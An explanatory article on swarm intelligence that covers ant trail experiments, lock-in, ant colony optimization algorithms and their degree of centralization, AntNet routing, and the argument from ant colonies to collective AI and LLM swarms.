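# Swarm intelligence and ant colony optimization as models for collective AI

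## How ant colonies solve problems without a leader

Swarm intelligence is problem solving by a group whose members follow simple rules on local information, with no controller. The usual example is an ant colony. Its workers find short routes to food, divide the labour of the nest and build structures many times their own size, although no ant has a map or a building plan. The queen lays eggs but does not direct the work. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have modelled algorithms on colonies, above all in ant colony optimization (ACO), a family of algorithms that build many candidate solutions at random and reinforce the parts of the good ones. Discussions of artificial intelligence also cite colonies as a precedent for the idea that intelligence could arise from many interacting agents instead of one powerful system, although colonies fail at some problems as well as solving others.

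### Origin and scope of the term

The term "swarm intelligence" comes from robotics. Martinoli's *Collective Complexity out of Individual Simplicity* traces it to work in 1989 by Gerardo Beni, Suzanne Hackwood and Jing Wang, who were simulating groups of simple, self-organizing robots. In *Swarm Intelligence: From Natural to Artificial Systems* (1999), Eric Bonabeau, Marco Dorigo and Guy Theraulaz broadened it to include "any attempt to design algorithms or distributed problem-solving devices" that draws on insect colonies or other animal societies. Read literally, their definition describes a branch of engineering, but biologists also use the term for the animals' collective ability itself.

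Each chapter of the book reports experiments on one insect behaviour, gives a model that reproduces it, and turns the model into an algorithm or a design for a group of robots. The pairings below follow Klügl's review, *Swarm Intelligence* (1999).

| Insect behaviour | Rule in the model | Engineering counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging along scent trails | Prefer strongly marked paths and add to the marks, which fade | Shortest tours through a set of cities; routing in communication networks |
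| Division of labour | Start a task once the need for it passes a personal threshold, which shifts with experience | Sharing out tasks among software agents or robots |
| Piling up corpses, sorting larvae | Pick up an item that lies among unlike items; drop it among similar ones | Robots that gather pucks; grouping of similar data |
| Building a wall around the queen | Drop items where the queen's scent has a certain strength | Grouping of data at locations chosen in advance |
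| Nest building | Add a brick, or move on, depending on the bricks nearby | Robots that assemble or rearrange themselves |
| Carrying large prey together | None; the book goes straight to robots | Robots that move an object jointly |

About a quarter of the book covers foraging, which had produced the most mature applications by 1999. Nearly all the chapters, however, involve stigmergy, a form of indirect coordination in which agents respond to changes that others have made to a shared environment.

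The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word "stigmergy" in 1959 to explain how termites build. Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella (1999) retell his observation in *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization*. Termites starting a new nest drop pellets of earth at random, without coordination. Once the pellets in a small area happen to reach a certain density, the heap stimulates termites to add more. The heaps grow into pillars, then arches, and eventually a whole nest. Grassé defined stigmergy as "the stimulation of the workers by the very performances they have achieved". According to Dorigo and colleagues, it differs from other communication in that the message is a physical change in the environment and only an insect that comes to the place can read it.

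Ants coordinate their foraging in the same way, by depositing and following a chemical called pheromone. Pheromone trails and termite heaps both depend on positive feedback, where a choice becomes more likely the more often it has been made. Pheromone also evaporates, which lets a colony forget old choices.

Some groups get good results without being swarms. Many teams depend on an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. That one agent holds the plan and is responsible for getting it right. A group can also lack a leader without being a swarm. Martinoli cites ALLIANCE, Lynne Parker's control system for robot teams, which has no central controller but needs every robot to know by radio what the others are doing. It works well for small groups but does not scale to swarms, because the information each robot uses is not local.

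Averaging differs from what an ant colony does because it requires independent guesses. If many people separately guess the weight of an ox, their errors partly cancel, and the mean is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses. Ants on a trail, however, respond to what earlier ants did. This lets a colony do something that no average of separate ants would achieve, but it can also amplify a chance event.

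### The double-bridge experiments

In 1990, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues published a basic experiment in which Argentine ants (*Linepithema humile*) travelled between nest and food over a bridge that split into two branches of equal length. Neither branch carried any pheromone at the start, so each ant picked at random, and by chance a few more took one branch. Ants lay pheromone as they walk, so that branch then smelled slightly stronger. The next ants slightly favoured it, and their marks widened the gap. After some early swings, most of the traffic ran over one branch, even though it was no better than the other.

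The model that Dorigo and colleagues give for this uses past crossings as a stand-in for pheromone. If U ants have taken the upper branch and L ants the lower, the next ant takes the upper one with probability

P(upper) = (U + k)^h / ((U + k)^h + (L + k)^h)

The constant k works like a number of imaginary earlier crossings added to each branch, so the larger it is, the more real marks it takes to sway an ant. The exponent h sets how sharply ants respond to a difference between the branches. Simulations match the behaviour of real ants when k is about 20 and h is about 2.

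Suppose that 70 percent of the ants so far have taken the upper branch. After 10 ants, 7 against 3, the next one takes it with probability 27² / (27² + 23²), or 0.58. After 100 ants with the same split the probability is 0.76, and after 1,000 it is 0.84. The lead tends to grow when this probability is above 0.70, the branch's existing share, and to shrink when it is below. The crossover comes at about 44 ants, which fits the pattern of early swings and later commitment. The colony commits to one branch only if the exponent h is greater than 1. With h equal to 1, the probability could never exceed the share already reached, and the colony would drift to some mixed split and stay there.

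Branches of unequal length bring in a second effect. Goss, Aron, Deneubourg and colleagues (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, used a bridge made of two identical modules, each with a short and a long branch. Every branch left the axis of the bridge at 30 degrees, so that the angle gave no hint, and the short branches lay on opposite sides in the two modules to cancel any bias to the left or right. Manoj and Ganga Prasath (2026), in *Emergent stigmergy and pheromone-guided decisions in a foraging collective*, set out the counts:

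- With equal branches, the colonies had no overall preference (12 trials out of 26 went one way), although within each trial the ants committed strongly to one branch.
- With one branch 1.4 times as long as the other, the short branch won in 15 trials out of 18.
- With one branch twice as long, the short branch won in all 14 trials, and in 11 of them it carried more than 80 percent of the traffic.

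A preference became visible four to eight minutes after the ants got access to the bridge.

No ant compares the two branches. In the model of Goss and colleagues, an ant needs 20 seconds to cross the short branch and 40 seconds to cross one twice as long. Argentine ants leave marks both on the way out and on the way back, so for 20 seconds after the first ants cross the short branch, it collects marks from both ends while the long branch collects them from only one. Positive feedback amplifies this head start, and the outcome depends much less on chance than it does on a bridge with equal branches. Dorigo and colleagues call this implicit evaluation, meaning that a path's length affects the colony through travel time without any ant measuring it. A lone ant can find a way to the food, but picking out the shorter way is emergent, which means it is an ability of the group that no ant has alone.

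The bridge experiment supports only limited conclusions because an ant has two options at each fork and cannot wander off. Dorigo and colleagues also point out that nobody had formally proved that pheromone trails lead to shortest paths in general.

### Lock-in and recovery

Positive feedback reinforces popular routes, which are not always good ones. This can lead to lock-in, where a group keeps to a poor choice although a better one is available. Goss and colleagues produced lock-in by first giving colonies only a long branch, then opening a branch half its length after 30 minutes. When they measured the traffic 20 to 30 minutes later, only 2 of 18 colonies had switched to the short branch. In trials where both branches were open from the start, the ants had found the short one every time.

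The choice rule makes ants very unlikely to try a new shortcut once a trail is established. Traffic in these experiments ranged from 317 to 1,043 ants in ten minutes, so 1,000 crossings is a low estimate for the first half hour. With 1,000 crossings on the old branch and none on the new one, the rule gives each ant about one chance in 2,600 of trying the shortcut. An ant that does try it leaves a mark that hardly changes the odds for the next. *Ants Can Learn to Forage on One-Way Trails* describes the same difficulty on established trails generally, where a shortcut cannot compete with the well-trodden path even if a few workers take it by chance.

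It is less clear how long the trap lasts. The pheromone of Argentine ants has a mean lifetime of roughly 30 minutes, but the equations of Goss and colleagues leave out evaporation, so lock-in is always permanent in their model, as Manoj and Ganga Prasath observe. Manoj and Ganga Prasath's own model includes evaporation, and in it a colony stays on the longer route only for a limited time. At the settings they plot, more than one steady state exists only when the two branches are within about 8 percent of the same length, so a colony should eventually switch to a shortcut half as long. The 1989 measurements show that colonies can stay stuck for 20 to 30 minutes, but they stopped about an hour into each trial, too early to show what would have happened later in the day.

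When a group of army ants loses the main foraging party and its trail, the ants may start following one another in a closed circle, called an ant mill. In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described a mill about 370 metres around, in which a single lap took an ant two and a half hours. Some mills go on until the ants die of exhaustion. A mill is worse than lock-in on the double bridge, where the colony still eats, if inefficiently, because its trail ends at food, while a mill's trail has no end. Each ant in the mill is following a rule that normally serves the colony well, and no signal from outside the circle corrects its course.

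An experiment in *Optimisation in a natural system* (Reid, Sumpter and Beekman, 2011) contrasts with these failures. The researchers gave Argentine ants a harder problem and changed it halfway through. They started from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one rod to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. All the legal positions and moves of the three-disc version form a network. They joined this network to its mirror image and built the result as a maze one metre long, with the nest at one end and sugar solution at the other. The maze has 32,768 routes that involve no turning back, and the two shortest run along the outer edges.

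The experimenters tested 60 colonies, half with 500 workers and half with 1,000. Half the colonies of each size could explore the maze for at least two hours before food was added. After one hour of foraging, the experimenters blocked whichever of the two shortest routes the ants were using more, and watched for another hour.

All the colonies connected their nest to the food. By the end of the first hour, about 93 percent of those with a clear trail had found a shortest route, except among small colonies that had not explored beforehand, where 43 percent had. After the blockage, 90 to 93 percent of the colonies that had explored beforehand found the remaining shortest route, compared with 73 to 79 percent of those that had not.

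The ants may have found the best routes only because they like to walk along edges, where the best routes in this maze happened to be. A test with 12 colonies in an open maze confirmed their preference for edges. Reid and colleagues therefore ran a variant with 24 colonies in which, after the first hour, they closed both outer connections and opened a single bridge through the middle. Ten minutes later, 25 percent of the colonies with prior exploration were using a new shortest route, compared with 8 percent of those without. By the end of the second hour the figures were 100 and 86 percent, though each is based on only seven colonies, because the others no longer had a trail to measure.

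Ants also leave pheromone when they explore without food, and this seems to help them later. Colonies that had explored beforehand built shorter networks with fewer detours, and individual ants walked faster on a marked maze (10.6 millimetres a second) than on a clean one (8.6). Reid and colleagues connect this with evidence that another species, the big-headed ant, uses two kinds of pheromone, a short-lived one that marks the way to food and a longer-lasting one that marks explored ground. With both, a colony can drop a route quickly and still keep a record of the terrain.

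Reid and colleagues present their result as contradicting the view that ants of this kind cannot adapt, but it does so only partly, because the two experiments changed different things. Goss and colleagues left the old route open and added a better one, while Reid and colleagues closed the old route. Ants that reach a blockage have to do something else, whereas an open trail still leads to food and keeps collecting pheromone even when a better one exists. The maze does contain a mild version of this second problem, since many ants first made a long zigzag detour around the blockage, which the colony later abandoned as the pheromone faded. But the detour was only minutes old when it had to compete, whereas the old route in Goss and colleagues' experiment had a half-hour lead.

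### What individual ants add

In the usual account of the double bridge experiment, ants only lay and follow trails. Martinoli criticized the 1999 book for including little about what else real insects do, such as learning, remembering routes and adjusting to how often they meet one another.

In *Trails and U-turns in the selection of a path*, Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) studied the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, whose colonies select the shorter of two paths. They compared models with their data and found that U-turns contributed much more to this choice than laying pheromone in both directions did. The proportion of ants that turned back after starting along a branch depended on the length and shape of the path and on the strength of the trail. The ants also laid different amounts of pheromone on differently shaped paths. Trail following then amplified the small differences in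 traffic that this behaviour had created.

A single cue can strongly affect how often ants make U-turns. In *Effect of the land area elevation on the collective choice in ants*, 4 percent of *Lasius niger* foragers heading for food turned back when they faced a rising branch, and 45 percent when they faced a falling one. Memory also affects which route ants take. In *Effect of Trail Bifurcation Asymmetry and Pheromone Presence or Absence*, memory raised the selection of a route 25 to 45 percent above random choice, while trail pheromone raised it only 11 to 34 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the work of Beckers and colleagues, who found no significant tendency for foragers to repeat the path they had used before.

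Some of these behaviours do not require a cleverer ant. In simulations discussed in *Are ants sensitive to the geometry of tunnel bifurcation?* (2008), ants found the shortest path through a network of trails only if they had a bias at asymmetrical forks, which might suggest that real ants assess the angles. *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations* tested this with small robots that wandered semi-randomly, avoided obstacles and could not detect forks. The robots behaved at forks much as Argentine ants do, so the shape of the path alone may produce the bias. That does not explain what Reid and colleagues saw at the blockage. Instead of going back along their strong old trail, the ants searched for a way round, going against the usual bias at up to seven forks in a row before they reached the open bridge. Reid and colleagues suspect that the ants used an internal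 compass.

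## Ant colony optimization and how decentralized it is

In 1991 Marco Dorigo, Vittorio Maniezzo and Alberto Colorni, at the Politecnico di Milano, based a search method on ants' trail laying. They called it Ant System, and it was the first ant colony algorithm. They tested it on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest closed tour that visits every city on a map once. Even a map of 30 cities has about 4 × 10³⁰ possible tours, too many to check one by one.

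### Ant System step by step

The program attaches a number, the pheromone, to every pair of cities and starts all the numbers at the same small value. In each round, a group of artificial ants build one tour each, city by city. Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle (2006), in *Ant Colony Optimization*, give the rule for a single step. An ant in city i moves to city j, if it has not yet been there, with probability

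p_ij = τ_ij^α · η_ij^β / Σ_l (τ_il^α · η_il^β)

Here τ_ij is the pheromone on the step from i to j, η_ij is 1 divided by the distance, and the sum runs over all the cities the ant has yet to visit. The exponents α and β set the weights of pheromone and distance. Dorigo found that α = 1 and β = 5 worked well. With β = 5 and equal pheromone, an ant is 32 times less likely to pick a city twice as far away as another. With β = 0, the ants ignore distance, and pheromone alone soon leads them all to the same tour, usually a bad one.

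Once every ant has finished, the program updates the pheromone on each step:

τ_ij ← (1 − ρ) · τ_ij + Σ_k Q/L_k

A fraction ρ of the old pheromone evaporates. Each ant k that used the step then adds Q/L_k, where L_k is the length of its whole tour and Q is a constant, so a step gains more pheromone when the tours that include it are shorter or when more ants use it.

Dorigo, Maniezzo and Colorni (1996), in *The Ant System*, also tried two versions in which ants deposit pheromone at every step, as real ants do. The researchers dropped both because depositing pheromone only at the end of the tour worked much better. A tour's length isn't known until the ant finishes it, so pheromone deposited earlier can reflect at most the length of single steps.

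On maps of 30 to 75 cities, Ant System did about as well as other general-purpose methods, or better. On larger maps it quickly found good tours but never reached the best known ones within the 3,000 rounds allowed.

### Why evaporation does not always prevent lock-in

A simple example of the update rule has two routes, one of length 1 and the other of length 2. Ten ants choose between them in each round, with α = 1, β = 0, ρ = 0.5 and Q = 1. Both routes start with pheromone 1, so on average five ants take each route in the first round. The short route then has pheromone 0.5 + 5 × 1 = 5.5 and the long one 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 3, so the short route's expected share in the next round is 5.5/8.5, or 0.65.

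In this case, the long route starts with a pheromone level of 9 and the short route with 1, which resembles the double-bridge trials in which the short branch opened late. The table shows the short route's share of the ants, calculated with expected values.

| Round | Equal start, α = 1 | Long route ahead, α = 1 | Long route ahead, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.004 |
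| 3 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.0004 |

With α = 1, the short route recovers from its bad start, and its share passes one half in the seventh round. With α = 2, it dies out, even though half the pheromone evaporates every round. Evaporation reduces the pheromone on both routes by the same factor, so only new deposits can change the ratio between them.

Let r be the short route's pheromone divided by the long route's. An ant on the short route deposits twice as much as an ant on the long one, so the ratio of new deposits is 2r^α. If α is 1, this is 2r, which is always larger than r, so the short route gains. If α is 2, it is 2r², which is larger than r only when r is above one half, so the long route keeps its lead permanently if it has more than twice as much pheromone. Evaporation affects how fast r changes, because it removes old pheromone, but the deposits determine whether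 r rises or falls. The exponent α has the same role as h in the double-bridge rule, where a value of about 2 fits real ants.

Expected values also make the case with α = 1 look safer than it is, because the number of ants that take the short route varies by chance. Each of the ten ants has a one in ten chance of taking it in the first round, so there is a 35 percent chance that none does. If none does, its pheromone halves and ants become less likely to try it in the next round. In about one run in eight, no ant ever takes it.

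### What the later versions change

Later algorithms concentrate the search more strongly on the best tours found so far. Stützle and Hoos (2000) explain in *MAX–MIN Ant System* that good tours in the travelling salesman problem tend to share many steps with the best possible tour, so the area around a good tour is a promising place to search. In their algorithm, only one ant deposits pheromone after each round, either the best of that round or the best of the whole run.

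On its own, this rule would make lock-in more likely, so the program keeps every pheromone value between a floor and a ceiling. It starts all the values at the ceiling so that the early ants explore widely, and it occasionally resets them.

The two-route example shows how the floor helps. With α still at 2, only the best ant depositing, and a floor of 0.1, the long route's pheromone settles at 1 while all the ants take it, because half evaporates each round and the best ant adds 0.5. Each ant then has about one chance in a hundred of taking the short route, so an ant tries it in roughly one round in ten. That ant has the best tour, so only it deposits. The short route rises to 1.05 while the long one falls to 0.5, and in the next round each ant takes the short route with probability 0.82. Without the floor, the short route's pheromone would keep halving and the ants would probably never try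 it. A floor would not be enough in the original Ant System, because the deposits of the nine ants on the long route would far outweigh that of the one ant on the short route.

*Ant Colony System* (Dorigo and Gambardella, 1996) takes another approach to the same problem. Nine times out of ten, its ants take the step that scores highest on pheromone and closeness combined. Otherwise they choose at random by the old rule. Only the ant with the best tour of the run so far adds pheromone, but every ant lowers the pheromone on each step it takes, moving the value back towards its starting level.

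Real ants do the opposite, but this rule keeps the artificial ants from all following the same tour. Dorigo and Gambardella tested it on a 48-city problem in which distances depend on the direction of travel. Over 25 runs, the average tour length was 14,625 with the rule and 15,308 without it, and the best tour in any run was 14,422.

### How much central control the algorithms need

In their 1999 survey, Dorigo and colleagues describe ACO as a colony of simple agents that communicate only through stigmergy. Parts of the algorithm fit that description. Each ant makes a random choice based on what it finds at its current city, without looking ahead, and no ant directs the others.

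But artificial ants have abilities that real ants lack. They remember every city they have visited, which they need in order to build a legal tour, and they know the distance to each city they could visit next. They also move in discrete time steps, which removes the head start that a short branch gets on the double bridge. In Ant System, every ant visits one city per step, so all of them finish together, however long their tours are. The program therefore has to add up the length of each tour and deposit more pheromone on shorter ones. Some real ants leave more pheromone on the way back from richer food, but they are responding to the food, not the length of the route.

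The pheromone is usually stored in one table in one computer's memory, which the program updates after all the ants have finished. Dorigo and colleagues use the term "daemon actions" for further steps that need global knowledge. The basic Ant System has no daemon actions, but Ant Colony System and MAX–MIN Ant System both depend on a daemon action because an ant cannot tell whether its tour is the best without comparing it with all the others.

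Most of the strongest versions also add local search, which swaps two or three links of a finished tour at a time until no swap makes the tour shorter. In their survey chapter *Ant Colony Optimization*, Dorigo and Stützle acknowledge that the successors of Ant System became "less and less biologically inspired" as their designers tried to catch up with competing methods. They add that researchers have since abandoned Ant System itself. So on fixed problems like the travelling salesman, the algorithm improved as it became more centralized.

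Sharing one pheromone table slowed early attempts to run the ants in parallel. In experiments on the Connection Machine CM-2, a computer with thousands of small processors, each ant had its own processor. Most of the running time went to communicating pheromone changes between processors, and the program performed poorly on larger problems. Splitting the colony into subcolonies on 16 more powerful processors gave a speedup nearly proportional to the number of processors. But that version still collected every ant's tour after each round and broadcast them all to every processor.

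### Ant colony optimization as a single learner

The same algorithm also has a description in which the ants are not agents at all. Meuleau and Dorigo, in *Ant Colony Optimization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, treat the pheromone table as the thing that learns. Any setting of the table gives every possible tour h a probability, and sending out an ant means drawing one tour from that distribution. The task is then to find the table that maximizes the average value of a tour, where short tours have high value:

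E(τ) = Σ_h Pr(h | τ) · 1/L(h)

Calculating the best direction of change exactly would require a list of all the tours, which would already solve the problem. A few sampled tours, or even one, give an estimate that is right on average. This is stochastic gradient descent, the method behind the training of neural networks. (Strictly it is ascent here, since the aim is to maximize.)

In the more stable of their two versions, the probability of a step is proportional to e^τ instead of τ. After an ant has passed through city x and completed a tour of length L, the pheromone on each step it could have taken from x to a city y changes by

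Δτ_xy = a · (1/L) · (δ − Pr(y))

where a is the learning rate, Pr(y) is the probability the ant had of choosing y, and δ is 1 if it went there and 0 if not. The step it took gains pheromone and the alternatives lose some. An unlikely choice shifts the table more than a likely one.

Ant System only approximates this rule. Its evaporation lowers every value in the table, however good the tours were, whereas the gradient rule doesn't change the value of a step the ant never had the chance to take. Meuleau and Dorigo point out that their algorithm is an instance of REINFORCE, an established reinforcement learning method. A broader framework by Mark Zlochin and colleagues groups ACO with other methods that sample solutions from a probability model and then adjust the model. One of these is the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of solutions, keeps the best and refits the model to them,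 without simulating ants.

On this reading, the number of ants is the number of samples per update. This does not prove the colony description wrong, because a distributed version is possible. Meuleau and Dorigo stress that an ant could make each of the updates in their method as it walks back along its tour, using only local information and its own memory. But all the ants in a standard ACO program have the same rule, aim and table, so one ant that made ten tours between updates would do as well as ten ants that made one each. The success of such a program is therefore weak evidence that many agents do better than one.

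### AntNet, a more distributed case

Routing in communication networks is a better example of decentralized ant colony optimization. In 1997 Gianni Di Caro and Dorigo proposed AntNet, which routes packets through networks like the internet. Each node keeps its own small table that lists, for every destination, the node's neighbours and a pheromone value for each. The values for each destination add up to 1.

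AntNet works in a continuous cycle:

- Every node regularly sends out ants, which are small packets, to destinations elsewhere in the network.
- At each node on the way, an ant picks the next link at random, favouring links with more pheromone and shorter queues. It waits in the same queues as the data and records how long the trip takes.
- On arrival it turns round and retraces its path through fast-track queues.
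- At each node it passes on the way back, it raises the pheromone of the link it had used. The size of the increase depends on how its trip time compares with other recent trips recorded at that node, since a time that is poor on a quiet network may be excellent on a busy one.

After adding Δ to one link's value, the node divides all its values for that destination by 1 + Δ, which takes the place of evaporation. If three links have values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first receives 0.25, the new values are 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16.

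AntNet's ants still remember their path, which real ants do not need to do, but in other respects the algorithm is closer to a real colony than Ant System is. Travel time again determines which routes gain pheromone, the marks lie where the ants pass, and no node holds the table for the whole network. According to Dorigo and colleagues, most ant-based routing algorithms have no daemon actions at all. In simulated networks of 8 to 150 nodes, AntNet delivered more data with shorter delays than the leading routing algorithms of the time. Such algorithms did not work when transferred unchanged to mobile networks, where devices move and links come and go, so researchers had to redesign them.

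Much of the difference comes from the problems themselves. An ordinary algorithm can easily find the shortest path through a fixed network. Routing is hard because delays change all the time and no node has access to all of them, so the information is scattered from the start. In the travelling salesman problem, the whole map is already in one computer's memory, and a program restricted to local information would ignore data it already had.

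### Convergence and performance

Walter Gutjahr was the first to prove that an ACO algorithm eventually finds an optimal solution, but for a variant that is not commonly used. Later proofs show that for Ant Colony System and MAX–MIN Ant System, the probability of having found an optimal solution approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows without limit.

In MAX–MIN Ant System, the pheromone floor guarantees every allowed step some minimum probability p, so each ant has a chance of at least about pⁿ of building the optimal tour of n cities, and over enough attempts one almost certainly will. This guarantee is weak. If p is 0.01 and there are 30 cities, pⁿ is 10⁻⁶⁰, far lower than the chance of guessing the best tour at random, and random guessing also succeeds eventually. The proofs rule out permanent lock-in, but lock-in could still last longer than anyone could wait. Other theoretical work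 estimates running times, mostly for simplified problems that faster methods already solve.

Theoretical work has also shown that results can get worse as a run goes on if the designer attaches pheromone to the wrong features of a problem. Christian Blum and Dorigo found that some steps collect pheromone merely because they appear in more of the candidate solutions than competing steps do.

For the plain travelling salesman problem, specialized solvers far outperform ACO. In 2006 one of them, Concorde, found a tour through 85,900 points and proved it optimal. That is more than a thousand times as many points as in Ant System's early tests. ACO has done better on problems with additional constraints. Dorigo and Stützle list versions that were among the best available for scheduling jobs in workshops and for planning tours that must visit each city within a set time window. In one test on ordering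 jobs with deadlines on a single machine, Ant Colony System with local search found the best known solution to every benchmark problem in every run.

Such results come from hybrids tuned to one type of problem, so they do not show what the ants contribute alone. Most also date from the 2000s and early 2010s, so they cannot establish how ACO compares with 2026 solvers. Dorigo and Stützle expect ACO to be most useful where nobody knows how to apply local search, or where conditions change quickly and only local information is available, as in AntNet's problem.

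### The criticism of metaphors

Kenneth Sörensen, an operations researcher at the University of Antwerp, attacked the wider fashion for nature-inspired algorithms in *Metaheuristics: the metaphor exposed* (2015). By then researchers had published optimization methods modelled on flowing water, musicians playing together and many kinds of insects. Sörensen argued that many of these papers described familiar techniques in new terms, which made it hard to see whether a paper contained anything new.

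Dorigo and his collaborators accepted much of this. In 2019 Christian Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle showed that one such method, the "intelligent water drops" algorithm, was a special case of ACO under other names. In 2022 Dorigo, Stützle and Sörensen were among the signers of a letter calling for action against the practice.

The defence of ACO itself is that it contributed a real technique, which can be described without mentioning ants. The algorithm builds solutions at random from parts, keeps a fading score for each part, and raises the scores of parts that occur in good solutions. The gradient reading supports this defence because it derives nearly the same procedure from mathematics alone. It also means that we can learn little about ant colonies from how well ACO performs. Engineers made the algorithm competitive with changes that have no counterpart on a foraging trail, such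 as letting only the best ant deposit pheromone and repairing its tour by local search.

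## The argument from ant colonies to collective AI

Most versions of ant colony optimization keep their pheromone in one central table, so the algorithm is a poor precedent for intelligence spread across many agents. The colony itself is a better starting point, and the argument from it to collective AI has four premises, the last of which is also the conclusion:

1. A colony solves problems that no member can.
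2. Its members are simple, act on local information and have no controller.
3. The ability lies in how the members interact, so other agents could have it too.
4. General intelligence could therefore appear first in a group of AI agents.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave a well-known version of the first three premises in "Ant Fugue", a dialogue in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). One character, an anteater, is friends with a colony named Aunt Hillary. The anteater converses with the colony by drawing trails in the ground and watching how the ants rearrange theirs, though no individual ant understands the conversation. The anteater explains that ants form teams, that teams join into larger teams, and that the shifting patterns at the top level are the colony's ideas, much as patterns of firing neurons are in a brain. The same ants once made up a different colony with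 a different personality. A flood destroyed that colony's organization but killed no ants, and they later regrouped as Aunt Hillary.

The flood illustrates Hofstadter's view that a mind depends on how its parts are organized, whatever the parts are. No real colony can hold a conversation, so the story explains what it would mean for a colony to have a mind without giving evidence that any colony has one. Brains are a stronger example, because individual neurons understand nothing but a human brain is generally intelligent. But a single artificial neural network also consists of many simple units, so the brain is as good a precedent for one large model as for a group of agents.

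Other writers have reached the same conclusion without relying on ants. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a model in which superintelligent capabilities come from coordinating many AI services, each limited to certain tasks. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite Drexler as a precedent in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, and argue that it may first appear as patchwork AGI, which is general intelligence in a network of agents that individually lack it. Their models for such a network are firms and markets.

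### Ants and people with the same puzzle

It is hard to test whether a group is cleverer than its members, because the two rarely face the same problem. *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle that works for individuals and for groups of every size. Longhorn crazy ants and people had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The T fits through only after an indirect series of turns, and the most obvious first move is wrong. The researchers used larger loads and mazes for larger groups.

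The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) reports that ants worked alone, in groups of about 7 and in groups of about 80, while people worked alone, in groups of 6 to 9 and in groups of 26. Some human groups could talk freely, but others had to keep silent, avoid gestures and wear masks and sunglasses, so they could communicate only by pulling on the load, as the ants did.

Marco Giancotti reports in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* that very few single ants ever solved the puzzle, while small groups solved it about half the time and large groups always did, given enough tries. People solved it in under 13 attempts about 60 percent of the time when working alone, about 17 percent in silent groups, and about 75 percent in talking groups. The researchers' own summary, the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, gives a less favourable account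 of the talking groups, which did about as well as their average member and worse than their best one. People outperformed ants on average, although the best ant groups beat the worst human ones.

Dreyer and colleagues explain the ants' improvement with a simulation. An ant that has just grabbed the load pulls it towards the nest, but after about ten seconds it pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving. In a small group, one newcomer can swing the load around, so the load wanders at random and keeps getting trapped in dead ends. In a large group, one ant has little effect, so the load keeps its direction. This steady motion acts as a short-term memory that no individual ant has. When the load hits a wall, it slides along the wall until it reaches an opening.

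The experiment supports a weaker form of the claim that colonies can do what their members cannot. A few lone ants did get through the maze, so the group made success more reliable. The memory is emergent in the strict sense, but it is useful because following walls happens to be a good way through a maze. Nothing in the experiment suggests that 80 ants would be better than one at an unrelated problem.

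### How simple the members are

Some apparent foresight in ants does come from simple local rules. In *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* (2025), researchers put small beads in the way of longhorn crazy ants hauling food. Ants that were not carrying removed the beads most likely to obstruct the load, as if they had planned the route, and this made the transport significantly faster. Brief contact with a fresh pheromone mark left by another ant triggered the clearing. After moving one bead, an ant had a 25 percent chance of clearing another, and needed no further information to do so.

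Load carrying is not entirely leaderless, though, because an ant that joins late knows where the nest is and steers for a few seconds. Ofer Feinerman, who led the ant and human experiment, says in *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, published on the European Commission's research portal CORDIS, that groups can get stuck in dead ends and that the navigational knowledge of individual ants helps to free them. The route memory and U-turns of foragers are also evidence of individual skill. A more accurate version of the second premise is that ants have modest skills of their own, lead only briefly, and never have an overview of the task.

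LLM agents, which are large language models run in a loop with tools, do not fit even this version. A single agent can describe the maze, suggest a plan and explain how pheromone trails work. That makes it more like the people in the experiment than the ants, and the people did worse when they had to cooperate as ants do. Feinerman told Nautilus that each person understands the puzzle and has different ideas about the moves, which makes it difficult to agree. Silent groups tended to settle on the most obvious move, partly because people went along with what they thought the others would choose. The same means of communication helped ants and hindered people, so a group's ability depends both on the pattern of interaction and on whether the members suit it.

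### Language models under swarm rules

Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025), in *LLM-Powered Swarms*, put language models into two classic swarm algorithms. They wrote each algorithm once in ordinary code and once as a set of prompts, using OpenAI's Swarm, a framework for coordinating agents in natural language.

The test of ant colony optimization had a short and a long path between two points, much like the double bridge experiment. In the language-model version, the model used one prompt to choose a path, a second to add pheromone and a third to evaporate it. Each version ran 30 trials of 18 rounds. The table shows how often each version chose the short path.

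| Version | Early rounds | Middle rounds | Late rounds | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 61.1% | 71.7% | 72.8% | 0.33 seconds |
| Language model | 52.2% | 86.7% | 100% | 54 seconds |

The language model did better because its prompt included instructions to explore at the start and to favour the path with the better ratio of pheromone to distance at the end. The prompt also gave the current round and the total number of rounds. The model never explored with an earlier prompt that contained only basic facts about the paths. Its two possible answers were "short" and "long", so it could identify the better option from the prompt, whereas no ant on a real bridge compares the branches.

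The ordinary version also takes distance into account, but it had no exploration schedule and needed more rounds. It reached about 98 percent by round 200, and 500 rounds took only 0.34 seconds. Rahman and colleagues consider the language-model version decentralized because each agent responds only to its own prompt. That is hard to accept for the exploration schedule, since the designers imposed it on the whole run.

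In the second test, which simulated flocking, the prompts left more to the model. In flocking, each bird avoids crowding its neighbours, moves towards their average position and matches their velocity. With prompts such as "move slightly", the three simulated birds stayed together less well than under ordinary code, kept worse spacing and varied more between trials. Thirty trials took 1,054 seconds with the language model and 3.5 seconds with ordinary code. So the language model did well when the prompt contained the strategy but badly when a strategy had to emerge.

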